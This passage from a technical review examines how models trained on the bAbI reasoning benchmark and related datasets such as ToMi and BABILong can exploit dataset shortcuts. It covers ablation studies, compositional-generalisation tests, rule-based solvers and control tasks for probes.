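The Emily story from the BERT study works the same way. Emily and the other wolf are afraid of cats, and the two mice are afraid of sheep. Without the question, the story leaves two equally likely answers (1 bit of uncertainty), so a guess between them is right half the time. Reaching this rate does not require linking the characters to their species. "Sheep" is the last word of two of the four sentences about fear, so always choosing the most frequent last word gives the right answer for half the characters, though not for Emily. The question alone helps little because species change between stories. For example, Emily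 is a mouse in the sample that Lee and colleagues give.

The same mathematics separates the type of a question from the rest of it. If $T$ is the type and $R$ is everything else in the question, such as the person's name, the contribution of the question splits into two parts:

$$I(A;Q \mid P) = I(A;T \mid P) + I(A;R \mid P,T)$$

In task 1, $T$ never changes, so the first term is zero. The question's entire contribution, 2 bits in the example with four rooms, comes from the name. A model can therefore lose the question type without becoming less accurate, but it still depends heavily on the question because it has to locate the person named there.

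The argument is weaker for a model trained on all 20 tasks together. Tasks 1 and 6 use the same events and plain sentences, but task 1 asks where somebody is and task 6 asks a yes-or-no question. Stories in tasks 2 and 8 both describe people moving around and handling objects, but the answer is a place in task 2 and a list of objects in task 8. Here the question type helps determine the answer, and a model that ignored it would confuse the tasks. Other clues might partly make up for this, since stories in task 2 are nearly twice as long on average as those in task 8.

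### Tasks 18 and 20

Some bAbI questions can be answered without the story, and the generator shows why. Task 18 is about whether one object fits inside another. It is meant to test chained comparisons, such as inferring that the chocolate fits in the box because it fits in the chest and the chest fits in the box. The generator's object list for this task sets the chocolate's size at 0.5 and a box of chocolates at 1, but sets no sizes for the suitcase, the container, the box or the treasure chest. As long as the program makes these four larger than the chocolate, every question about the chocolate has a predictable answer.

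Four of the five questions in Lee and colleagues' task 18 sample mention the chocolate. Two ask whether it fits in the box, one asks whether the box is bigger than the chocolate, and one asks whether the box fits in the chocolate. A model that has learned that the chocolate is always the smaller object can answer all four correctly without reading the story. The story's contribution to these answers, $I(A;P \mid Q)$, is therefore zero. Only the fifth question, "Does the box fit in the container?", requires the story.

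Task 20 asks where characters will go and why they did something. Its characters follow fixed rules that link a state to a place and an object:

| State | Place | Object |
|---|---|---|
| hungry | kitchen | apple |
| thirsty | kitchen | milk |
| tired | bedroom | pajamas |
| bored | garden | football |

Under these rules, "Why did Yann get the pajamas?" can be answered without the story, because only tired characters get the pajamas. The same is true of questions about why someone went to the bedroom or the garden. "Why did John go to the kitchen?" leaves two possible answers, hunger and thirst, so the story can contribute at most 1 bit. The story matters most for "Where will Yann go?", which gives no clue to Yann's state. If the four states were equally common, the question alone would leave 1.5 bits of uncertainty about the answer, and always answering "kitchen" would be right half the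 time.

The order of events makes the question redundant as well. In the task 20 sample of Lee and colleagues, each of the six questions is about the event in the sentence just before it. After "Yann is hungry", the question is where Yann will go. After Yann picks up the apple, the question is why he got it. A model could predict the question from the last sentence and answer it without seeing it. Task 20 mixes "where" and "why" questions, but the story determines the type, so the term $I(A;T \mid P)$ is zero here too, for a different reason than in task 1.

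Whether these patterns count as shortcuts depends on what the task is for. Weston and colleagues wanted models to learn from task 20 that hungry people might go to the kitchen, and intended the training set to contain all the common sense the test requires. A model that connects the apple with hunger has therefore learned part of the intended lesson, but it can give the right reason for Yann's action without checking that Yann was hungry. The fixed size of the chocolate in task 18 is a clearer problem, because a model that has learned the size can skip the chain of comparisons the task was meant to test.

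### Solving the tasks with programmed rules

Lee and colleagues also showed how little machinery bAbI requires. They did not train a network to reason. Instead, they represented every person, object and place as a vector of length 1 and programmed the operations themselves. Let $f$, $m$ and $g$ be the vectors for the football, Mary and the garden. The program stores "Mary got the football" as the matrix $fm^T$ and "Mary travelled to the garden" as $mg^T$. Multiplying the two matrices combines the facts:

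$$(fm^T)(mg^T) = f(m^Tm)g^T = fg^T$$

The middle term disappears because $m$ has length 1, so $m^Tm = 1$. The result has the form that the program uses for "the football is in the garden".

To answer "Where is the football?", the program multiplies $f^T$ by each stored matrix. The product is close to zero for sentences about other things, because the vectors for different things are nearly at right angles. The program takes the most recent sentence with a large product. If that sentence says that Mary has the football, the program looks up Mary in the same way and returns her latest location. If Mary drops the football in the garden, the program stores the garden as its location, so her later moves don't change the answer.

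The same lookup handles the deduction task. The program gives each character the vector of its species, so Emily would get $w$, the vector for wolf. "Wolves are afraid of cats" is $wc^T$, and multiplying by Emily's vector gives $w^T(wc^T) = c^T$, the vector for cats. For task 16, in which the reader infers an animal's colour from another animal of the same species, the program multiplies "Lily is a lion" by "Lily is green" to get "lions are green".

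Tasks 17 and 19 need more, because positions can differ both vertically and horizontally. For path finding (task 19), Lee and colleagues gave each compass direction a matrix, with north as the inverse of south and east as the inverse of west. The program can then compare all 16 two-step routes and choose the one that connects the two rooms. For relative positions (task 17), they used matrices that have the same effect applied once or twice, because an object below something that is below a square is also below the square.

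In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations*, Smolensky, Lee and colleagues (2016) connected these operations to formal logic. Two rules are enough for their example from task 3:

- **Transitivity:** if the apple is with John and John is in the office, the apple is in the office.
- **Persistence:** something that is in a place stays there at the next moment unless an event changes this.

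In one story, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. The question is where the apple was before the kitchen. John still has the apple as he walks (persistence), so it is wherever he is, first in the office and then in the kitchen (transitivity). After he drops it, he no longer has it, but it stays in the kitchen (persistence). The answer is the office, where the apple was immediately before the kitchen.

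On the test data, Lee and colleagues' program scored 100% on 18 tasks, 99.8% on task 5 and 99.5% on task 16. The best earlier models with the same 1,000 training examples per task had reached only 72% on task 17 and 36% on task 19. The remaining errors point to flaws in bAbI. In task 5, two test stories have wrong answers because the answer key doesn't reflect the most recent time an object changed hands. In task 16, the evidence can conflict. One story has two green lions and a yellow lion, and the question is what colour a fourth lion is. The answer key has "green", but the sentence about the yellow lion is the most recent.

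The program depended on reading the sentences accurately. Lee and colleagues used a standard parser and a simple tool for recognising names, which made no errors because bAbI has so few words and no ambiguous grammar. Smolensky and colleagues assumed that another program had already turned the sentences into logical statements. Templates therefore make the language nearly trivial to understand, but the program still has to combine the facts.

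Lee and colleagues concluded that judging a network's capacity by its bAbI scores alone could be dangerous, since one kind of inference solves most of the tasks. This is a reason to doubt that the 20 tasks test 20 separate skills, but not to think that every successful model relies on an unintended shortcut. Task 2, for example, tests the skill of tracking an object by tracking the person who carries it, so the short procedure that solves it is the intended reasoning.

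One way to tell intended reasoning from a shortcut is to ask whether the rule would still work outside bAbI. Transitivity and persistence also apply to real people and objects, but the rule that a pronoun refers to somebody in the previous sentence often fails in ordinary text. Searching only two-step routes works because of a setting in the generator. According to *bAbI tasks*, a user can change the path length to three, which would make such a search fail. Lee and colleagues' program contains rules of both kinds, so even a perfect score from a program whose every step is known does not show how much of bAbI requires general reasoning.

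### Several rules can give the same answer

The mutual-information test detects when a model could ignore the whole question or the whole story, but not when a poor rule uses both. For example, a model could find the sentence where somebody drops the object and return the last place mentioned before it. In the ICLR story, Jason travels to the office and leaves the milk there, so this rule correctly gives "office".

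In a task 2 story from Lee and colleagues, Mary takes the football to the garden, John goes to the office, Sandra goes to the garden, and Mary drops the football. The rule returns "garden" because Sandra has just gone there, and the correct reasoning returns "garden" because Mary is there, so comparing answers with the key cannot distinguish them. If Sandra had gone to the bathroom, only the correct reasoning would have given the right answer.

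Models can also fail to use an available cue. If a task 15 story has four characters and the question is equally likely to be about any of them, the best guess from the story alone is right at least a quarter of the time. The LSTM of Weston and colleagues scored only 21%. Finding out which cues a trained model uses requires changing its input, for instance by hiding the question, or looking inside the model.

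## Behavioural tests: removing the question, and recombining the templates

Researchers have looked for shortcuts in bAbI models by changing what a model reads and checking how its answers change. Some scrambled the question or the story before training and measured how often the model still answered correctly. Others trained models on ordinary bAbI data, then tested them on stories that combine the same kinds of sentence in new ways.

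### Training without the question or the story

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, scrambled bAbI and several other reading datasets. For bAbI they trained a key-value memory network, a small model that stores the story in a memory and looks up the parts that match the question. Theirs used three rounds of lookup. They trained it on three versions of each task: the ordinary data, a passage-only version that kept each story and its correct answer but drew the question at random, and a question-only version that randomised the story instead. The table gives the percentage accuracy on seven of the tasks.

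| Task | Full data | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, where a person is | 100 | 18 | 53 |
| 2, where an object is | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| 3, where an object was | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| 13, where a person is, with "and" and pronouns | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| 15, deduction about fears | 100 | 34 | 64 |
| 18, relative size | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| 20, motives | 100 | 70 | 100 |

The paper reports that passage-only models score above 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks, but that count includes task 14, which its table gives as exactly 50%. Chance accuracy also varies between tasks. Task 18 has yes/no questions, so 53% is close to chance. In task 1, naming a place at random would be right only about 17% of the time.

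Several of these scores agree with what the generator's code and sample stories suggest. In task 18, the chocolate is always the smaller object, and the network gets 91% without the story. In task 20, the order of events reveals the next question, and the network scores no lower when the real question is missing. Its question-only score on task 20, 70%, is also close to a rough prediction of 75%. That prediction assumes that the four states are equally common, and so are the three forms of question (where someone will go, why they went there and why they took an object). The best guesses without the story would then be right 50%, 75% and 100% of the time, respectively.

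On task 1, guessing the most crowded room would be right about 46% of the time once all four people have a location. The network's 53% is plausible because some questions come after only two sentences, when the story has mentioned at most two people. The 94% on task 13 is harder to explain. A network could score this well if most questions were about the pair who had moved last, since the answer would then be the last place mentioned. This is a guess, because Kaushik and Lipton report only accuracies.

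The passage-only test probably removes only part of the question's information. If the random questions came from the same task, as seems likely with one model per task, every question in task 1 was still a "where" question, so the network lost the person's name but kept the question type. Its score would then measure how well it could answer without the name.

### What the passage-only scores leave open

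On task 3, the network did better with random questions (60%) than with real ones (39%). Real questions can't contain less information than random ones, and a network could always learn to ignore them, so the 39% reflects a poorly fitted model. The same problem affects the claim that passage-only models "match" the full model on task 16, where the scores are 47% and 48%. Both are far below what simple programmed rules achieve.

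Kaushik and Lipton write that the network encodes the story as a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order. Such a network could not tell "The kitchen is north of the bedroom" from "The bedroom is north of the kitchen", yet it scored 100% on task 4, the word-order task. Either the network had some information about order, or the test questions could be answered with less of it than intended.

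A more important limit is that a high passage-only score shows that the question was often redundant, not that the network avoided the reasoning. The story of John and the football, for example, mentions only one object, so a network trained on task 2 could infer what the question is about. To answer "playground", it would still have to connect the football with John and John with the playground. The 86% on task 2 may come largely from stories like this, or from stories where a cruder rule happens to work, and the score would be the same either way.

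Kaushik and Lipton found a very different pattern on SQuAD. They used a stronger network, QANet, and scored it by F1, which here measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers. QANet scored 79.1 with the full data, 4.0 with only the question and 14.8 with only the passage. This fits van Aken and colleagues' view that keeping track of the question helps a model on SQuAD. But part of the contrast comes from the answer format. A bAbI model chooses from a handful of words, while a SQuAD model has to mark the right stretch of a paragraph, so blind guessing scores far lower on SQuAD.

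Shortcuts of this kind also occur in datasets built from natural text. The Children's Book Test takes 20 consecutive sentences from a real book and removes a word from the next sentence, which serves as the question. When the missing word was a verb, the memory network scored 55.7% from the question alone and 52.5% with the story as well. For prepositions, it scored 56.9% and 55.2%. A program built the questions, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that such datasets escape scrutiny because nobody has to read them closely.

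### New combinations of familiar elements

All the scores so far come from stories made by the same process as the training data. Tamari and colleagues used their Dyna-bAbI generator to test bAbI models out of distribution. They focused on compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of elements that appeared separately in training. For example, a model that has learned about pronouns in one task and about carrying objects in another should be able to follow a story in which John goes to the garden and "he" then picks up the milk.

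Let $\mathcal{C}^i_{\text{train}}$ be the set of events, constructions and question forms in training task $i$. The test set has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{test}} = \bigcup_i \mathcal{C}^i_{\text{train}}, \qquad \mathcal{C}_{\text{test}} \neq \mathcal{C}^i_{\text{train}} \text{ for every } i$$

Every element of the test therefore occurs somewhere in training, but no single training task contains them all. Tamari and colleagues built one test from seven tasks about giving and about where people and objects are (tasks 1, 2, 3, 5, 11, 12 and 13), and another that adds tasks 6 to 10. They trained all the models in the next table on the original bAbI data. T5 and RoBERTa are language models pre-trained on large amounts of text. BiDAF is a general question-answering network without such pre-training. STM and EntNet are memory networks developed with tasks like bAbI in mind,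 and STM held the best published result on bAbI at the time.

| Model | 7 tasks, original test | 7 tasks, new combinations | 12 tasks, original test | 12 tasks, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 99.8 | 62.7 | 99.5 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa | 100.0 | 57.7 | – | – |
| BiDAF | 100.0 | 30.5 | – | – |
| STM | 99.4 | 26.7 | 99.3 | 35.7 |
| EntNet | 96.8 | 22.2 | 96.2 | 32.0 |

RoBERTa and BiDAF selected their answers from the story's text, so they could not produce the numbers, lists and yes/no answers of the larger set. The experiment also included BERT, the model in van Aken and colleagues' probing study, which scored 100% on the original task 2 and 47.6% on the new combinations of the seven tasks.

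All the models fitted the bAbI training data almost perfectly, but when tasks were combined, the pre-trained ones kept about twice as much of their accuracy as the others. The models had clearly not all learned the same rules, since more than one rule fits the original data, and pre-training seems to have led T5 and RoBERTa to learn rules that generalise better. On a smaller test that combined only tasks 2 and 11, T5, RoBERTa and even BiDAF stayed above 97%, while STM fell to 67.6%.

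The fall may not be due entirely to shortcuts, because the new questions are harder as well as unfamiliar. They need 2.5 supporting facts on average, compared with about 1.7 for the original ones. T5 correctly answered 87% of the one-fact questions, 72% of the two-fact questions and 54% of the three-fact questions. Longer chains of facts therefore explain some of the fall, but not all of it, because one-fact questions also became harder.

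Some of the test questions also require a model to infer that a giver and a receiver are in the same place, which the original tasks never require. A model that fails these questions may not have taken a shortcut. On questions whose supporting facts included a gift, T5 scored 12% when the answer needed two facts and 30% when it needed three. These made up 567 of the roughly 3,000 questions. Without them, T5's accuracy is about 71%, still nearly 30 points below its score on the original test.

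### More questions or more varied stories

Tamari and colleagues then tried to repair the training data in two ways. First they kept the original stories and added every possible question about where people and objects were, which supplied the missing information about giving. Then they generated new stories and discarded the easy ones until questions with few and many supporting facts were about equally common. In these varied stories, pronouns and the other special constructions still appeared only with movement, so the test combinations were still absent from training. The table shows how each kind of training affected T5.

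| Training data | Training questions | Original test | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tasks, original | 63,000 | 99.8 | 62.7 |
| 7 tasks, more questions | 190,158 | 99.1 | 71.6 |
| 7 tasks, varied stories | 17,000 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| 12 tasks, original | 108,000 | 99.5 | 67.4 |
| 12 tasks, more questions | 368,831 | 99.4 | 72.2 |
| 12 tasks, varied stories | 24,772 | 97.7 | 84.8 |

On the seven tasks, training on the varied stories helped far more than training on the extra questions, with less than a tenth as many examples. Some of this gain must come from practice on long chains of facts, which the original data mostly lacks. Tamari and colleagues say T5 scored slightly lower on the original test because some original stories are much longer than any in the varied set.

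Van Aken and colleagues' phrase "static structure" covers both the sentence forms and the arrangement of events, which can vary separately. The varied stories use the same stock of sentence forms as the original ones, but change how events follow one another and how many of them a question depends on. So T5 could generalise fairly well with a small stock of sentence forms, at least on the seven tasks. Only probing can settle whether this kind of variety would also preserve question-type information.

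T5 could learn the difficult combinations when it saw examples of them. Tamari and colleagues first trained it on the original tasks, then on a small amount of data like the new test's. With 500 examples per question type, it scored over 90% on both the seven-task and the twelve-task versions, so the architecture's limits can't explain most of the earlier failure. The original stories did too little to favour a rule that also works on the new ones over a rule that doesn't.

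### Asking for the same fact in two ways

Even the T5 model with varied training on twelve tasks had not learned to track people's locations consistently. Tamari and colleagues took 446 yes/no questions whose answer was "yes", such as "Is Bill in the bathroom?", and turned each into a "where" question about the same story. Knowing that Bill is in the bathroom is enough to answer both versions.

| | "Where" version correct | "Where" version wrong |
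|---|---|---|
| Yes/no version correct | 209 | 4 |
| Yes/no version wrong | 145 | 88 |

T5 got 79% of the "where" questions right but only 48% of the yes/no questions. In 145 cases it named the right place and then failed to confirm that the person was there. In a typical error, the story included a sentence like "Bill is either in the hallway or the office", and T5 answered "maybe" even though later sentences made clear where Bill was. In training, "maybe" was often the right answer to questions about a person mentioned in an "either ... or" sentence.

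These errors suggest that T5 followed a particular rule, answering "maybe" if the person in the question appears with "either". They also show that T5 used the form of the question. A model trained on many bAbI tasks can evidently give the right kind of answer without reliably working out the facts of the story.

T5's accuracy was near zero on some yes/no questions about stories in which two people are together and each is in one of two places. For example, if Bill and Mary are together, Bill is in the kitchen or the bedroom, and Mary is in the bedroom or the garden, they must both be in the bedroom. Guessing would have scored higher, so T5 was probably applying a wrong rule quite consistently.

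### Does the new test resemble real reading?

A test can be difficult without being useful. To check this, Tamari and colleagues used concurrence, a measure that Liu and colleagues had proposed for comparing benchmarks. Two benchmarks have high concurrence if they rank a set of models in a similar way. The comparison covered 20 question-answering models, 10 of them with pre-training, and SQuAD served as the benchmark of natural text. One of the two statistics they used was Kendall's rank correlation. If $C$ pairs of models come in the same order on both benchmarks, $D$ pairs come in opposite orders and there are $n$ models without ties, then

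$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and $-1$ for reversed ones. The new test on seven tasks had a $\tau$ of 0.78 and a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with SQuAD. For the original seven tasks, the Pearson correlations lay between $-0.4$ and 0.08. The original task 2 shows why they were so low. On that task, 16 of the 20 models scored exactly 100%, so it could not rank those 16.

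Much of the 0.92 correlation arises because pre-training helps on both SQuAD and the new test. Every pre-trained model beats every model without pre-training on both, and two separate clusters of points will produce a high correlation almost by themselves. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation is about 0.75 within the pre-trained group and about 0.48 within the other group. The new test does track SQuAD better than the original tasks do, but this doesn't show that the two benchmarks require the same reasoning.

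### Theory-of-mind stories without theory of mind

Another way to show that a benchmark permits shortcuts is to implement one and run it on the benchmark. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019) did this for ToM-bAbI, a dataset that other researchers had built in bAbI's format. Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe. In the Sally–Anne test, the best-known test of this ability in children, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands Sally's false belief will expect her to look in the basket.

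ToM-bAbI contains such stories, along with stories in which nobody is mistaken, and asks four kinds of question. Le and colleagues answered all of them with rules about words and their order:

- If the question contains "beginning", return the first location of the object.
- If it contains "really", return the last location.
- If it contains "look", return the last location before the last "exited", or simply the last location if nobody leaves after the first statement of where the object is.
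- If it contains "think" (for questions about what one person thinks another believes), do the same with the first "exited".

Suppose Isla and Benjamin are in a room with a cabbage in the pantry. Benjamin leaves, and Isla moves the cabbage to a drawer. If the question is where Benjamin will look, the rules find the last location before "exited" and return "pantry", which is correct. They never use Benjamin's name, so they would return "pantry" for Isla too, although she moved the cabbage herself. These rules scored 100% on both versions of ToM-bAbI because its stories follow three fixed sequences of events.

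Le and colleagues then built a new dataset, ToMi. It varies the order of events, adds irrelevant people and objects, and varies whose belief the question is about. They also put six questions to every story and introduced joint accuracy, which gives credit for a story only if all six answers are right:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_J = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\ \prod_{q \in Q_s} \mathbf{1}(\hat{a}_q = a_q)$$

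Here $S$ is the set of stories, $Q_s$ the set of questions about story $s$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the model's answer $\hat{a}_q$ is the correct answer $a_q$ and 0 otherwise. The table compares the rules with three neural networks that can solve the original bAbI tasks.

| | ToM-bAbI | ToMi, average | ToMi, joint | ToMi, false beliefs about location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 100.0 | 77.5 | 36.5 | – |
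| Memory network | 90.7 | 77.2 | 44.3 | 12.6 |
| Relation network | 94.4 | 86.0 | 57.4 | 10.4 |
| EntNet | 94.9 | 90.6 | 66.8 | 55.0 |

The average scores on ToMi would look respectable on their own, but they hide the failure on false-belief questions, the only ones where somebody's belief differs from reality. Two of the networks got these right less often than random guessing between the old and new containers would. They were most likely answering with the object's real location, which is also the correct answer whenever nobody is mistaken.

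The rules prove that ToM-bAbI can be solved without theory of mind, but not that the networks had learned these particular rules. Most of the networks' mistakes on ToM-bAbI had another cause. The stories are fairly long, and an object's first location could fall outside the part of the story that fit in a network's memory.

According to *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), many reasoning tests for children are now easy for frontier models, and books and websites have discussed the Sally–Anne test extensively. A correct answer may also come from familiarity with the test, and changing the order of events in a generator would not necessarily remove that familiarity.

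### Current language models on bAbI

Researchers usually test large language models on bAbI without fine-tuning them on it, often with the stories embedded in much longer texts. *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) scatters the sentences of bAbI stories, in their original order, through text from books to reach a chosen length. The model has to find the story's sentences and then answer the usual question. The paper also tests models with no added text, which helps separate difficulty with the task itself from difficulty with the length.

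Without added text, the models' median accuracy was 99% on task 1, 64% on task 2, 38% on task 3 and 28% on counting. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 85% on task 2, and no model did when the story was surrounded by book text. These models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence about today's strongest models. Even so, a shortcut learned from bAbI's templates would raise scores on bAbI, so a model that does badly on the plain stories is failing for some other reason.

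A more recent experiment separates the two kinds of failure. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on the BABILong version of task 3. They then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples of up to 8,000 tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with their method, which assigns tokens position numbers from a much longer range so that the model trains on positions that occur in long texts.

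| Training | No added text | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 21.0 | 23.9 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.4 | 93.1 | 88.9 | 63.0 |
| Randomized YaRN | 89.5 | 93.8 | 93.4 | 83.9 |

The untrained model fails at the task itself. Its accuracy hardly depends on length and is close to what guessing among five rooms would give. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model struggles with length instead. It does well on short texts but loses accuracy on long ones, and better training on positions removes much of that loss. Neither failure is evidence of a shortcut, but the jump from 20% to 95% might involve one. Because the training and test stories share their templates, the model may have learned to follow an object through three facts, or something narrower that works on these stories. Mehta and colleagues call their long texts out of distribution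 only because the texts are longer.

Length is also the obvious explanation for the results in *STILL* (2026), which compares versions of Llama 3.1 8B with a memory of only 256 tokens. They scored 93% to 100% on task 1 without added text and 1% to 10% at 4,000 tokens, where most of the text no longer fits in the memory. But other things also make long texts hard. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, analysed 6,550 questions about natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, using four models that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Among texts of equal length, scores were lower when the evidence was more spread out or when the answer took more dependent steps. Doubling the number of steps went with about as large a drop as doubling the length. These are associations, and the questions aren't from bAbI. The researchers first used the question-only test as a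 routine filter, removing every question that a screening model could answer without the text.

BABILong does contain one shortcut for finding the facts. The bAbI sentences use so few names and objects that a fine-tuned model can learn to recognise them by their words and ignore the surrounding book. Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that irrelevant bAbI sentences with the same vocabulary partly offset it. The shortcut may partly explain why fine-tuned models with only 130 to 140 million parameters solve the tasks at lengths where GPT-4 fails. However, it only helps a model find the story, and the model must still choose the relevant sentences within it.

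The small vocabulary matters in short texts too. In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025) started from SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model that scored 54.9% on bAbI. They trained it either on many passes over the original 1,000 examples per task or on the same amount of text without repeats, generated with many more names and objects. Training on the varied data gave substantially better results on a test whose names and objects appeared in neither set. This is consistent with repetition tying a model's rules to particular words, but the varied set also contained far more distinct stories, which could explain the difference. Its sentences still came from templates, so the test did not measure how well the model handles new sentence forms.

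### Inferring a rule from the errors

A model that answers a story wrongly isn't using a rule that gets that story right. This is the strongest conclusion that behaviour allows, and it is enough to show that the BERT, T5 and STM models trained on bAbI had not learned a general procedure for following people and objects. Many other rules remain possible, and similar average scores don't show that two systems use the same one. On ToMi, the memory network averages 77.2% and the hand-written rules of Le and colleagues average 77.5%, but the network got all six questions right for 44.3% of the stories and the rules for only 36.5%, so their errors must be distributed differently across the stories.

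More targeted tests can narrow down the possible causes of an error. The new stories in Dyna-bAbI differ from the old ones in several ways at once, so a wrong answer can rarely be traced to one cause. T5's "maybe" errors may be easier to trace. If deleting the sentence with "either" changed T5's answer to "yes", that sentence must have caused the error. Even then, T5 might be reacting to the word "either", to the mention of two places or to the whole sentence form, and each possibility would need its own test story.

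Some systems produce explicit rules, so nobody has to infer them in this way. In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, Borroto, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3.3 only to translate bAbI sentences into logical statements. A separate program then searched for logical rules that fit the training answers, such as rules for when a person starts and stops carrying something. The system solved 15 of the 20 tasks with 100% accuracy, and two more after the researchers helped it, for example by defining how to count. It failed on tasks 2, 3 and 5, which neural networks often solve, because there were too many possible rules to search. Where it succeeded, a reader can inspect the rules and judge whether they would work outside bAbI, whereas fine-tuning BERT or T5 produces only millions of adjusted parameters.

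## Testing the probes: shortcuts in the data that probes are trained on

A probe, like a model trained on bAbI, can learn a shortcut when its training data allows an easier rule than the intended one. This matters for van Aken and colleagues' result because they compared probe scores before and after fine-tuning. If a score depends heavily on cues in the probing data, it may stay the same while BERT's representations change, or fall even though BERT still represents the property.

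### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates memorisation with the word "walk". A probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence.

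A control task keeps the sentences and the set of labels but gives every distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. "Walk" might always be an adjective and "Paris" always a verb. Grammar can't predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

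Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with one that had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, both on the first layer of the language model ELMo.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The larger probe is 0.1 points better on the real task, but it learned the random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo represents grammar. A much smaller hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual method for limiting such probes, did not help.

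The same measurements can change how one interprets a difference between layers. From ELMo's first layer to its second, the linear probe's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.6% on the real task and from 71.2% to 65.2% on the control task, so selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Individual words were evidently harder to recognise in the second layer. The probe may therefore have done slightly worse on the real task because it was less able to memorise answers, while the grammatical information stayed the same or even improved.

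Accuracy on a control task depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the vectors come from a model with random weights. It is therefore a poor measure of the probe alone, but it is useful for comparing two models because it indicates how easily a probe can recognise words in each. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language (where "walk" can be a noun or a verb) and may make the task fairly trivial.

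Random labels also don't directly measure cues that many words share. Hewitt and Liang's larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, probably because it combined the capital letter with the final "s". Selectivity alone would not reveal this cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining models' internals, still lists control tasks as a baseline for probes, but finding shared cues requires studying the probing data.

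### Grammar scores that hardly move

Van Aken and colleagues, and Merchant and colleagues (2020), had found that training BERT to answer questions made little difference to its scores on grammar probes. This was puzzling because answering questions should require some grammar, such as working out who "he" is, so the training should improve those scores. The puzzle led Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) to study the probes' training data in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*

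Ray Choudhury and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on SQuAD, HotpotQA and two multiple-choice datasets, ReCoRD and MultiRC. They then ran four edge probes with a linear classifier, testing for coreference and named entities, as in the 2019 study, and for parts of speech and semantic roles (who did what to whom). They also trained BERT on versions of SQuAD and HotpotQA in which random noun phrases replaced the correct answers. The probe scores are micro F1, which here is equivalent to accuracy.

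| Fine-tuning data | Question answering | Semantic roles | Coreference | Parts of speech | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.1 | 81.2 | 96.1 | 93.0 |
| SQuAD | 81.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 95.3 | 92.4 |
| ReCoRD | 57.0 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 95.8 | 93.4 |
| MultiRC | 63.7 | 80.7 | 82.3 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| HotpotQA | 77.0 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 94.3 | 90.9 |
| SQuAD, random answers | 7.4 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
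| HotpotQA, random answers | 12.5 | 74.0 | 79.5 | 92.0 | 86.2 |

The coreference score was 81.2 before fine-tuning and between 80.2 and 82.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on random answers cut the SQuAD model's question-answering F1 from 81.9 to 7.4, but the coreference score fell only to 78.9.

This contrast is less striking than it looks, because training on random phrases teaches BERT to give wrong answers, and a model can do that while still representing who "he" is. However, the semantic-role and entity scores fell by more than 6 points on the same model. The probes also received output from BERT's first layer as well as its top layer, which could have steadied the scores if fine-tuning changed the first layer less, but Ray Choudhury and colleagues report no significant difference with other arrangements.

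### Questions that need coreference

A model may also do well on SQuAD without using coreference, in which case we would not expect its probe score to rise. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore turned to Quoref, a dataset whose questions people wrote to require coreference. In one passage, Frankie Bono is a hitman, and a later sentence includes "he goes to purchase a revolver". To answer a question about the first name of the person who buys a revolver, a reader has to connect "he" with Frankie Bono.

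Because even these questions might have shortcuts, the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Word overlap and answer type:** A program chose the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question, predicted what type of name the question asked for, and returned a name of that type from the sentence. This gave the exact answer to about 6% of the Quoref questions, against at least 21% on SQuAD.
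- **Scrambled pronouns:** The researchers replaced every pronoun in the passage with a random string of the same length. If a model could still answer the question, they removed it. This eliminated 56% of the questions.

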